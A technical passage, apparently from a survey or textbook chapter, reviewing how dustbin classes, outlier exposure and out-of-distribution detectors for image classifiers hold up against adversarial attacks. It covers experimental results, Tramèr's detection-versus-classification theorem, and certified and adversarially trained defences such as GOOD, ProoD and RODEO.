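The dustbin with the score $(h_1+h_2)/2+0.25$ forms a strip between cats and dogs, which an attacker has to cross to turn a cat into a dog or a dog into a cat. The dustbin with the score $3|h_3|$ leaves the path to "dog" open, as in the church windows. In both networks, the nearest boundary is closer than in the vanilla network. Both would therefore look less robust in a study that reported only the distance to the nearest change of label, even though the first network makes errors harder to cause.

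A short distance to rejection can also lead the network to reject clean images, but how many depends on the direction. If natural variation within a class rarely moves an image that way, few clean images end up in the dustbin. The "legitimate" directions of Abbasi and colleagues and the rejection rate on clean test images are both ways to check for this problem.

Networks trained with outlier exposure also need two distances, but a threshold on the highest probability replaces the dustbin. Where two classes tie for the highest score, neither can have a probability above 0.5, so with a threshold above 0.5, every continuous path from one known class to another passes through a band of rejected inputs. In a two-class network, Yang and colleagues' lead of 0.75 corresponds to a confidence of 0.875, so their thickness is the width of that band on the image's side of the decision boundary when the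 threshold is 0.875. But vanilla networks have such a band as well, and an attacker can step across it to a point where the wrong class's probability exceeds the threshold. A dustbin doesn't guarantee even this band, because it may leave gaps through which known classes touch.

With a small change, existing methods can measure both distances. The search used by Paiton and colleagues ends when any class outscores the correct one, so on an augmented CNN it would return the shorter of the two distances. To find $d_{\text{err}}$, the search should end only when a wrong known class outscores both the correct class and the dustbin. Repeating the search with perpendicular perturbations would show whether the dustbin blocks only the easiest route to an error or many routes.

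Rejection rates on fast-gradient-sign images cannot replace this measurement, because those images are too far from the originals. Abbasi and colleagues changed all 3,072 values of each CIFAR-10 image by 0.03, which moves an image by about 1.66 units. In Paiton and colleagues' vanilla network, 98 out of 100 images were within 0.25 units of a wrong class.

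## Attacks on ordinary and outlier-trained networks

A dustbin class rejects many altered images, but an attacker needs only one small change that makes the network assign an image to the wrong known class. How easily the attacker finds it depends on what they know about the network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of knowledge. With *zero knowledge*, the attacker computes the attack on an undefended network, unaware of the defence. With *limited knowledge*, the attacker knows the kind of defence, trains another network with it and transfers attacks from that network to the target. With *perfect knowledge*, the attacker computes the attack on the defended network.

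### Attacks that ignore the dustbin

The black-box tests of Abbasi and colleagues are at the zero-knowledge level. The researchers took test images that a vanilla network classified correctly, computed attacks on that network, and gave the altered images to networks with different starting weights. They used 2,000 images for most attacks, but only 100 for the Carlini-Wagner attack because it is slow. They altered each of those 100 images twice, once towards the second most likely class and once towards the least likely.

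The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10. The four columns on the right show what the dustbin class was trained on. "PGD" is Abbasi's later name for the iterated gradient-sign attack.

| Attack | Vanilla | PGD examples | Outliers | Blends | Outliers and blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 63.84 | 0 | 31.29 | 54.09 | 25.39 |
| PGD | 48.81 | 0 | 32.79 | 35.72 | 24.96 |
| Targeted gradient sign | 63.76 | 0 | 31.75 | 59.17 | 24.32 |
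| DeepFool | 43.18 | 39.36 | 22.58 | 40.36 | 16.93 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 57.50 | 54.00 | 35.00 | 43.50 | 21.50 |
| Average | 55.42 | 18.67 | 30.68 | 46.57 | 22.62 |
| Clean images rejected | – | 0.10 | 5.69 | 1.55 | 8.74 |

Training on both outliers and blends more than halved the errors on four of the five attacks and nearly halved them on PGD, although the network had seen no adversarial examples in training. The Carlini-Wagner rates could be off by six or seven points because they come from few images, but the drop from 57.50% to 21.50% is much larger. However, the network also rejected 8.74% of clean images.

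The dustbin trained on PGD examples has the lowest average error, but only because three of the five attacks are variants of the gradient-sign method. It rejected every image from those three attacks but hardly helped against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. If we average the three gradient-sign results and count them as one attack, its average error is 31.1%, compared with 21.1% for training on outliers and blends. An attacker can choose the method, so the worst result matters more than either average.

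On MNIST, most of the drop in misclassification came from the blends. With letters as the only outliers, the augmented network still misclassified 83.83% of DeepFool images and 66.51% of Carlini-Wagner images. Adding blends cut these rates to 4.80% and 15.01%, and using blends without letters gave 12.07% and 29.50%. DeepFool images lie just across the boundary between two digits, where letters provide few examples and blends of similar digits provide many. Abbasi compares the blended digits to adversarial examples that don't depend on any particular network. The blended photographs look much less like real attacks, which may be why blends alone did so little on CIFAR-10.

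The benefit also shrinks when the vanilla network already classifies most of the transferred images correctly. On CIFAR-100, a dustbin class trained on Tiny ImageNet photographs and blends reduced the error rate on DeepFool images only from 22.80% to 18.41%, while accuracy on them fell from 77.20% to 66.27%. If predictions for the other images stayed the same, about seven in ten rejections replaced a correct answer. Under Abbasi's penalty rule, this dustbin lowers the total penalty on DeepFool images only if the penalty for a rejection is less than 0.29 times the penalty for an error.

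### Attacks on the augmented network itself

Abbasi and Gagné also attacked the augmented networks directly, with two steps of the gradient-sign method. The dustbin classes in these networks were trained on outliers but not on blends. The table shows how often the attack put an image into a wrong known class.

| Dataset | Attack | Vanilla | Augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gradient sign | 91.91 | 37.39 |
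| MNIST | Targeted gradient sign | 94.48 | 35.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient sign | 89.18 | 49.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Targeted gradient sign | 86.86 | 58.93 |

The altered CIFAR-10 images differed from the originals by about the same amount for both networks, so smaller changes do not explain the lower success rate. At least part of the reason is that the untargeted attack does nothing to avoid the dustbin, and Abbasi and Gagné count an image classified there as a failed attack.

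The targeted version partly avoids the dustbin, because the researchers did not allow the dustbin as a target. On CIFAR-10, it did slightly worse than the untargeted version against the vanilla network but almost ten points better against the augmented one. However, it only raises the target's score and does nothing specific to keep the dustbin's score down. In Abbasi's later tests, some targeted attacks still ended in the dustbin.

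Two steps are also very few, and Abbasi and Gagné note that more steps can raise the success rate but also change the image more. At least 49% of the CIFAR-10 attacks on the augmented network can therefore succeed with changes of this size, and a better attack could succeed more often. In her thesis, Abbasi does not claim that augmented networks are robust to all attacks, and she writes that carefully adapted attacks could still evade the dustbin.

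### An extra class under an adapted attack

Carlini and Wagner had already run such an adapted attack on a closely related defence. In 2017 Grosse and colleagues proposed giving the network an extra class for adversarial examples, which is a dustbin class with attacks as its only outliers. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this defence for MNIST and trained the extra class on examples of their own attack. When the attacker did not know about the defence, the network recognised 98.5% of the altered digits as adversarial and classified half of the rest correctly.

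An attacker with perfect knowledge succeeded every time by treating the extra class as one more class that the target class has to outscore. The average length of the change rose 10%, from 2.05 for the undefended network to 2.26 for the defended one. On CIFAR-10 the increase was below 5%, and the defence was weak even against an attacker with zero knowledge, since catching 70% of the attacks meant rejecting 40% of clean images.

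The dustbin network's extra class had created a nearby region of rejection in the directions that the old attack took, but the distance to a wrong known class had hardly changed. Neither the 98.5% rejection rate on transferred images nor the augmented CNN's rates of 25% to 51% on CIFAR-10 could show this.

The result may not apply to the augmented CNN, because Grosse and colleagues' extra class contained no unrelated photographs. Outliers and blends could fill more of the space between classes than adversarial examples do, so the smallest successful change would be larger. The published tests of the augmented CNN don't show whether this happens, because none of them used an attack that lowers both the dustbin's score and the correct class's.

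### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Rejecting an altered image looks easier than classifying it correctly, since the network doesn't have to work out the right label. Florian Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the advantage is limited. Call a detector robust on an image at distance $\epsilon$ if it classifies the clean image correctly, and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within $\epsilon$. From any such detector, one can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust on the same image at distance $\epsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered input $\hat x$, the classifier works as follows:

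1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If the detector gives a label, output that label.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, search for an input $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ that the detector accepts, and output the label of $x'$.
3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

To see why this works, suppose that an attacker has moved an image $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to produce $\hat x$. The original $x$ then lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, and the detector accepts it, so the search always finds something. It might find a different input $x'$, but by the triangle inequality

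$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon ,$$

and the detector never gives a wrong label within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The label of $x'$ must therefore be correct.

For example, put a cat at 0 and a dog at 2 on a number line, and let the detector accept only inputs within 0.4 of either. No change shorter than 1.6 turns the cat into an input accepted as a dog. If an attacker moves the cat to 0.7, the detector rejects it, and the classifier searches from −0.1 to 1.5, where the only accepted inputs are cats. The search also finds only cats after any other change shorter than 0.8, which is half of the detector's 1.6. Similarly, an error-correcting code can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

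Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects every input that has a differently classified neighbour within $\epsilon/2$. These inputs include clean images near a decision boundary, so the detector's accuracy on clean images may be only as high as the classifier's accuracy under attack.

For a deep network, the search in the second step is far too slow to use. The theorem is still informative because the construction needs no additional training data, and Tramèr points to growing evidence that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. A detector that seems to imply a classifier far better than any known one has therefore probably not faced a strong enough attack. He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 failed it. Three of them are detectors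 whose measurements of feature space are also used to describe where adversarial examples lie:

| Detector | Dataset and attack limit | Implied accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST, $L_2$ 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |

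The right-hand column dates from 2021, and better classifiers since then would narrow the gaps. Tramèr also treated tests on fixed attacks as approximating the worst case, which the detectors' designers did not always claim. For *certified* methods, where a proof covers every change within the limit, the detector and classifier results agree closely. One certified detector reached 37% on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, and a certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255.

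The augmented CNN passes this check. It failed on 13.35% of clean CIFAR-10 images, counting rejections, and on 25.39% of gradient-sign images with a limit of 0.03, or about 8/255. If we treat that attack as the worst case, the implied accuracy is at least 61%, below the 79% that the best classifier reached at 4/255. But passing means little here, because the same calculation gives the vanilla network at least 27%, which is far too high. In Paiton and colleagues' vanilla network, nearly every image was much closer to a wrong class than the distance these attacks move an image. The true worst-case accuracy of a vanilla network is therefore close to zero, and transferred images greatly overstate its robustness. They may do the same for the augmented CNN.

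The theorem allows outlier training to help somewhat, because outliers are extra data. But a dustbin that stopped adapted attacks at one distance would imply a classifier that is robust at half that distance, so a large gain from training on unrelated photographs would be surprising.

### Outliers altered to look familiar

The attacks described so far start from an image of a known class. An attacker can also start from an outlier and alter it so that the network accepts it. Let $S(x)$ be a detector's score, with a high score meaning "familiar". The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ with $\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon$ that makes $S(x+\delta)$ as high as possible. The opposite attack lowers the score of a known image so that the detector rejects it. Tramèr's theorem covers neither case directly, since an outlier has no correct label among the known classes.

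When attacks lower the scores of known images and raise those of outliers, AUROC can fall far below the 50% of random guessing. Suppose a known image scores 0.9 and an outlier 0.6, and an attack can shift each score by 0.2. The known image then scores 0.7 and the outlier 0.8, so the detector ranks them in the wrong order. If this happens to every pair, AUROC is zero. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) reports such afall for a vision transformer that uses its highest probability to detect outliers. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 was 99.5% on unaltered images and 0.0% when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

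Ordinary outlier training does not prevent this, because its loss depends only on the outliers and not on nearby images. The toy network gives the house number scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog, 0 for truck and 5 for the dustbin. The dustbin loss is 0.07, so there is almost nothing for training to correct. If a small change to the image raises the cat score by 2 and lowers the dustbin score by 2, the network classifies the house number as a cat, and the loss at the altered image is 1.36.

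### Training on the worst nearby outlier

The obvious remedy is to apply the idea of adversarial training to the outliers, by searching around each one for the version that the network handles worst and training on that:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{in}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{out}}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L_{\text{out}}(x'+\delta)\right].$$

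In the example, the outlier term would then be 1.36 instead of 0.07, and training would keep adjusting the network until it assigned the whole neighbourhood of the house number to the dustbin.

Several methods use variants of this loss. In ACET, the method that Hein and colleagues used on noise images, $L_{\text{out}}$ is the logarithm of the highest class probability. ATOM uses a dustbin class and repeatedly selects new outliers from a large pool, favouring those that are hard for the current network to recognise. RATIO trains the network to give all classes equal probability on outliers. It also trains on altered known images with their true labels, so both terms of its loss contain a maximisation.

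The inner search finds a bad change, but not necessarily the worst one, so a network can learn to resist the search used in training and still fail under a stronger attack. The training also protects only the neighbourhoods of the outliers it uses. Hein and colleagues trained their network around noise images, so it still gave full confidence to adversarial examples made from test images.

### Certified limits on confidence

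Certified methods replace the search with a calculation that covers every possible change. GOOD, which Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein proposed in 2020, computes a lower and an upper limit on the value of every unit, layer by layer. Suppose two pixel values are both 0.5, an attacker can change each by up to 0.1, and a unit computes $2x_1 - x_2$. Its value is normally 0.5, and under attack it stays between 0.2 and 0.8. The next layer's limits are calculated from these, and the last layer's limits give an upper limit on the network's confidence. GOOD trains the network to keep that upper limit low around outliers.

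The limits are always valid, but they can be very loose. For example, if a later unit subtracts one of two identical copies of the unit above from the other, the result is always zero, but the calculation treats the copies as independent and gives limits of −0.6 and 0.6. This looseness accumulates over the layers, which makes large networks difficult to certify.

ProoD, which the same researchers proposed in 2022, trains a separate detector to estimate the probability $p(i|x)$ that an input comes from the training distribution, and certifies only this detector rather than the whole classifier. It then combines the detector and classifier using the ideal outlier-exposure formula, $p(i|x)\,p(k|x) + (1-p(i|x))/K$, for $K$ classes. Since $p(k|x)$ cannot exceed 1, if the detector's estimate stays below $u$ around an outlier, the final confidence stays below $u + (1-u)/K$. With ten classes and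 $u = 0.2$, that bound is 0.28, whatever the classifier's output. The detector is also built to keep confidence from approaching 1 far from the data, as it unavoidably does in an ordinary ReLU classifier. But the guarantee covers only altered outliers, so an altered image of a cat that the detector accepts can still be classified as a dog.

*Randomized smoothing* can also provide a certificate. It averages a detector's score over many noisy copies of the input, which limits how much a small change to the input can alter the score. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) applies it to a detector of manufacturing defects. On images of one type of product, no change with an $L_2$ length of up to 0.2 can lower the AUROC below 98.2%. Certifying larger changes requires more noise, and too much noise hides the defects.

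### Which outliers help under attack

Mirzaei and colleagues argue that outliers for this kind of training must be both varied and close to the known images. They show the benefit of closeness with a simple model in which the known images and the test outliers follow Gaussian distributions with means of 0 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1. If the training outliers are centered on $a'$, the best boundary between them and the known images is at $a'/2$. Under an attack that can move an input by 0.5, the detector misses 7% of the test outliers when $a'$ is 4, 31% when it is 6 and 69% when it is 8.

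To show that variety matters, they consider a worst case in which the training outliers form a single group and the test outliers lie on the opposite side of the known images. The detector then misses all the test outliers. Spreading the training outliers evenly over a sphere around the known images would remove this weakness, but no real dataset can come close to that in thousands of dimensions.

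Their method, RODEO, tries to produce such outliers from the known images. It finds words close in meaning to a class name, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds descriptions of damaged objects, such as "broken screw". An image generator then starts from a noisy version of a known image and steers it towards one of these words or descriptions. A filter removes results that still match the original class. The network puts the remaining images in a dustbin class and trains on the worst nearby version of every image, known or not.

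The table compares AUROC on clean images and under a PGD attack that alters both known images and outliers. The values are averages over several OOD datasets. ALOE and ATD are two other methods that combine outlier exposure with adversarial training.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 99.5 | 0.0 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
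| Adversarial training, no outliers | 80.5 | 18.9 | 70.0 | 12.7 |
| ATOM | 82.7 | 24.4 | 91.6 | 3.6 |
| ALOE | 97.8 | 5.0 | 79.3 | 24.9 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 69.1 | 87.7 | 54.8 |
| RODEO | 93.2 | 69.5 | 88.1 | 64.7 |

The CIFAR-10 values for ATOM and ALOE appear to have been swapped. In all five of the paper's other comparisons between the two, ALOE withstands attacks much better. This is expected because ALOE trains on both altered known images and altered outliers, while ATOM alters only the outliers. An attacker who can also push known images towards rejection defeats ATOM easily. These tests use larger changes and attack both kinds of image, which makes them harder than the tests some of the older methods were designed for, so the low values do not contradict the original papers.

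RODEO and ATD perform about equally on CIFAR-10, and RODEO is ten points better on CIFAR-100. An AUROC of 69.5% under attack still means that about three in ten comparisons between a known image and an outlier come out in the wrong order. Two stronger families of attack lowered RODEO's result on CIFAR-10 by less than a point, so that result is more credible than one tested against a single attack.

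The choice of outliers explains much of the differences. In another experiment, Mirzaei and colleagues kept the training method fixed, treated one class at a time as known, and changed only the outliers:

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Six datasets, clean | Six datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 64.4 | 15.2 | 54.8 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3 | 69.3 | 76.6 | 36.5 |
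| RODEO's generated images | 87.4 | 70.2 | 85.1 | 65.6 |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary ImageNet photographs were almost as good as the generated images. RODEO's large advantage across the six datasets comes from digits and medical scans, for which ImageNet has no similar photographs. On head scans, the AUROC under attack was 1.3% with ImageNet outliers and 68.6% with generated ones. On defective industrial objects, even the generated images gave only 14.9%. Outliers that resemble the known images therefore matter at least as much under attack as without one, but generating them is only worthwhile if suitable real ones are missing.

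### Results from 2025 and 2026

A detector can become much less reliable at the threshold a user sets even when its AUROC stays fairly stable. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) trains a network against attacks and then increases their strength. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack lowered AUROC by only 6.72% but doubled the share of outliers accepted at a 95% true-positive rate. Attacking known images and outliers together also did more damage than attacking either alone, so a test that attacks only one makes a detector look more robust.

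Detectors built on large pretrained networks still need a defence against attacks. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes detectors that use a pretrained network's feature space to compare a product image with a few normal examples. Under attack, their AUROC fell from more than 75% to between 21% and 34%, so they mostly ranked defective objects as more normal than intact ones. With a defence and four normal examples, AUROC under attack was 76.2%, 61.8% and 59.4% on three datasets. These tests covered defects rather than unfamiliar classes, but neighbour distance is a common score for detecting both.

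Other researchers leave the network unchanged and make its score harder to manipulate. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) do this in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*. Their detector, ROSS, adds random noise to an image many times and computes an ordinary detection score for each copy. It takes the median $m$ of these scores and their typical distance $\sigma$ from the median, and combines them:

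$$S = \min(t, m) + \max(0,\, m - t)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right).$$

The threshold $t$ is set so that 95% of known validation images score above it. An image above the threshold gets a bonus, which is larger when its score is more stable. With $t = 0.5$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and a median of 0.8, the final score is 1.4 if $\sigma$ is 0.05 and 0.95 if $\sigma$ is 0.2. An image with a median of 0.4 gets no bonus, because far-OOD images can have very stable but low scores.

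Stoica and colleagues expect unfamiliar images to have less stable scores, but stability alone is a fairly weak signal. On unaltered images, with CIFAR-10 as the known data, it had an average AUROC of 70.45%, compared with 83.73% for the median alone. They report that under attack their detector, ROSS, beats earlier methods by up to 40 points. It also resists attempts both to raise and to lower the score, while some earlier detectors resist only one. They attribute this partly to ROSS using no gradients. This doesn't guarantee robustness, because an attacker can still follow the gradient of the underlying score averaged over many noisy copies. A fair test has to attack the complete score in this way.

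*TriScore* (2026) treats adversarial examples as the OOD inputs and tests how well detectors separate them from clean ImageNet images. Abbasi and colleagues hoped a dustbin class would do much the same, but these detectors work on networks without outlier training. The TriScore detector combines an energy score with tests near the decision boundary and with altered copies of the image. It had the highest AUROC in 27 of 40 combinations of attack and network. On a vision transformer, its average AUROC was 63.11%, against 61.99% for GEN, a score based on a generalised form of entropy. Both detectors therefore ranked, on average, more than a third of the pairs of clean and adversarial images in the wrong order.
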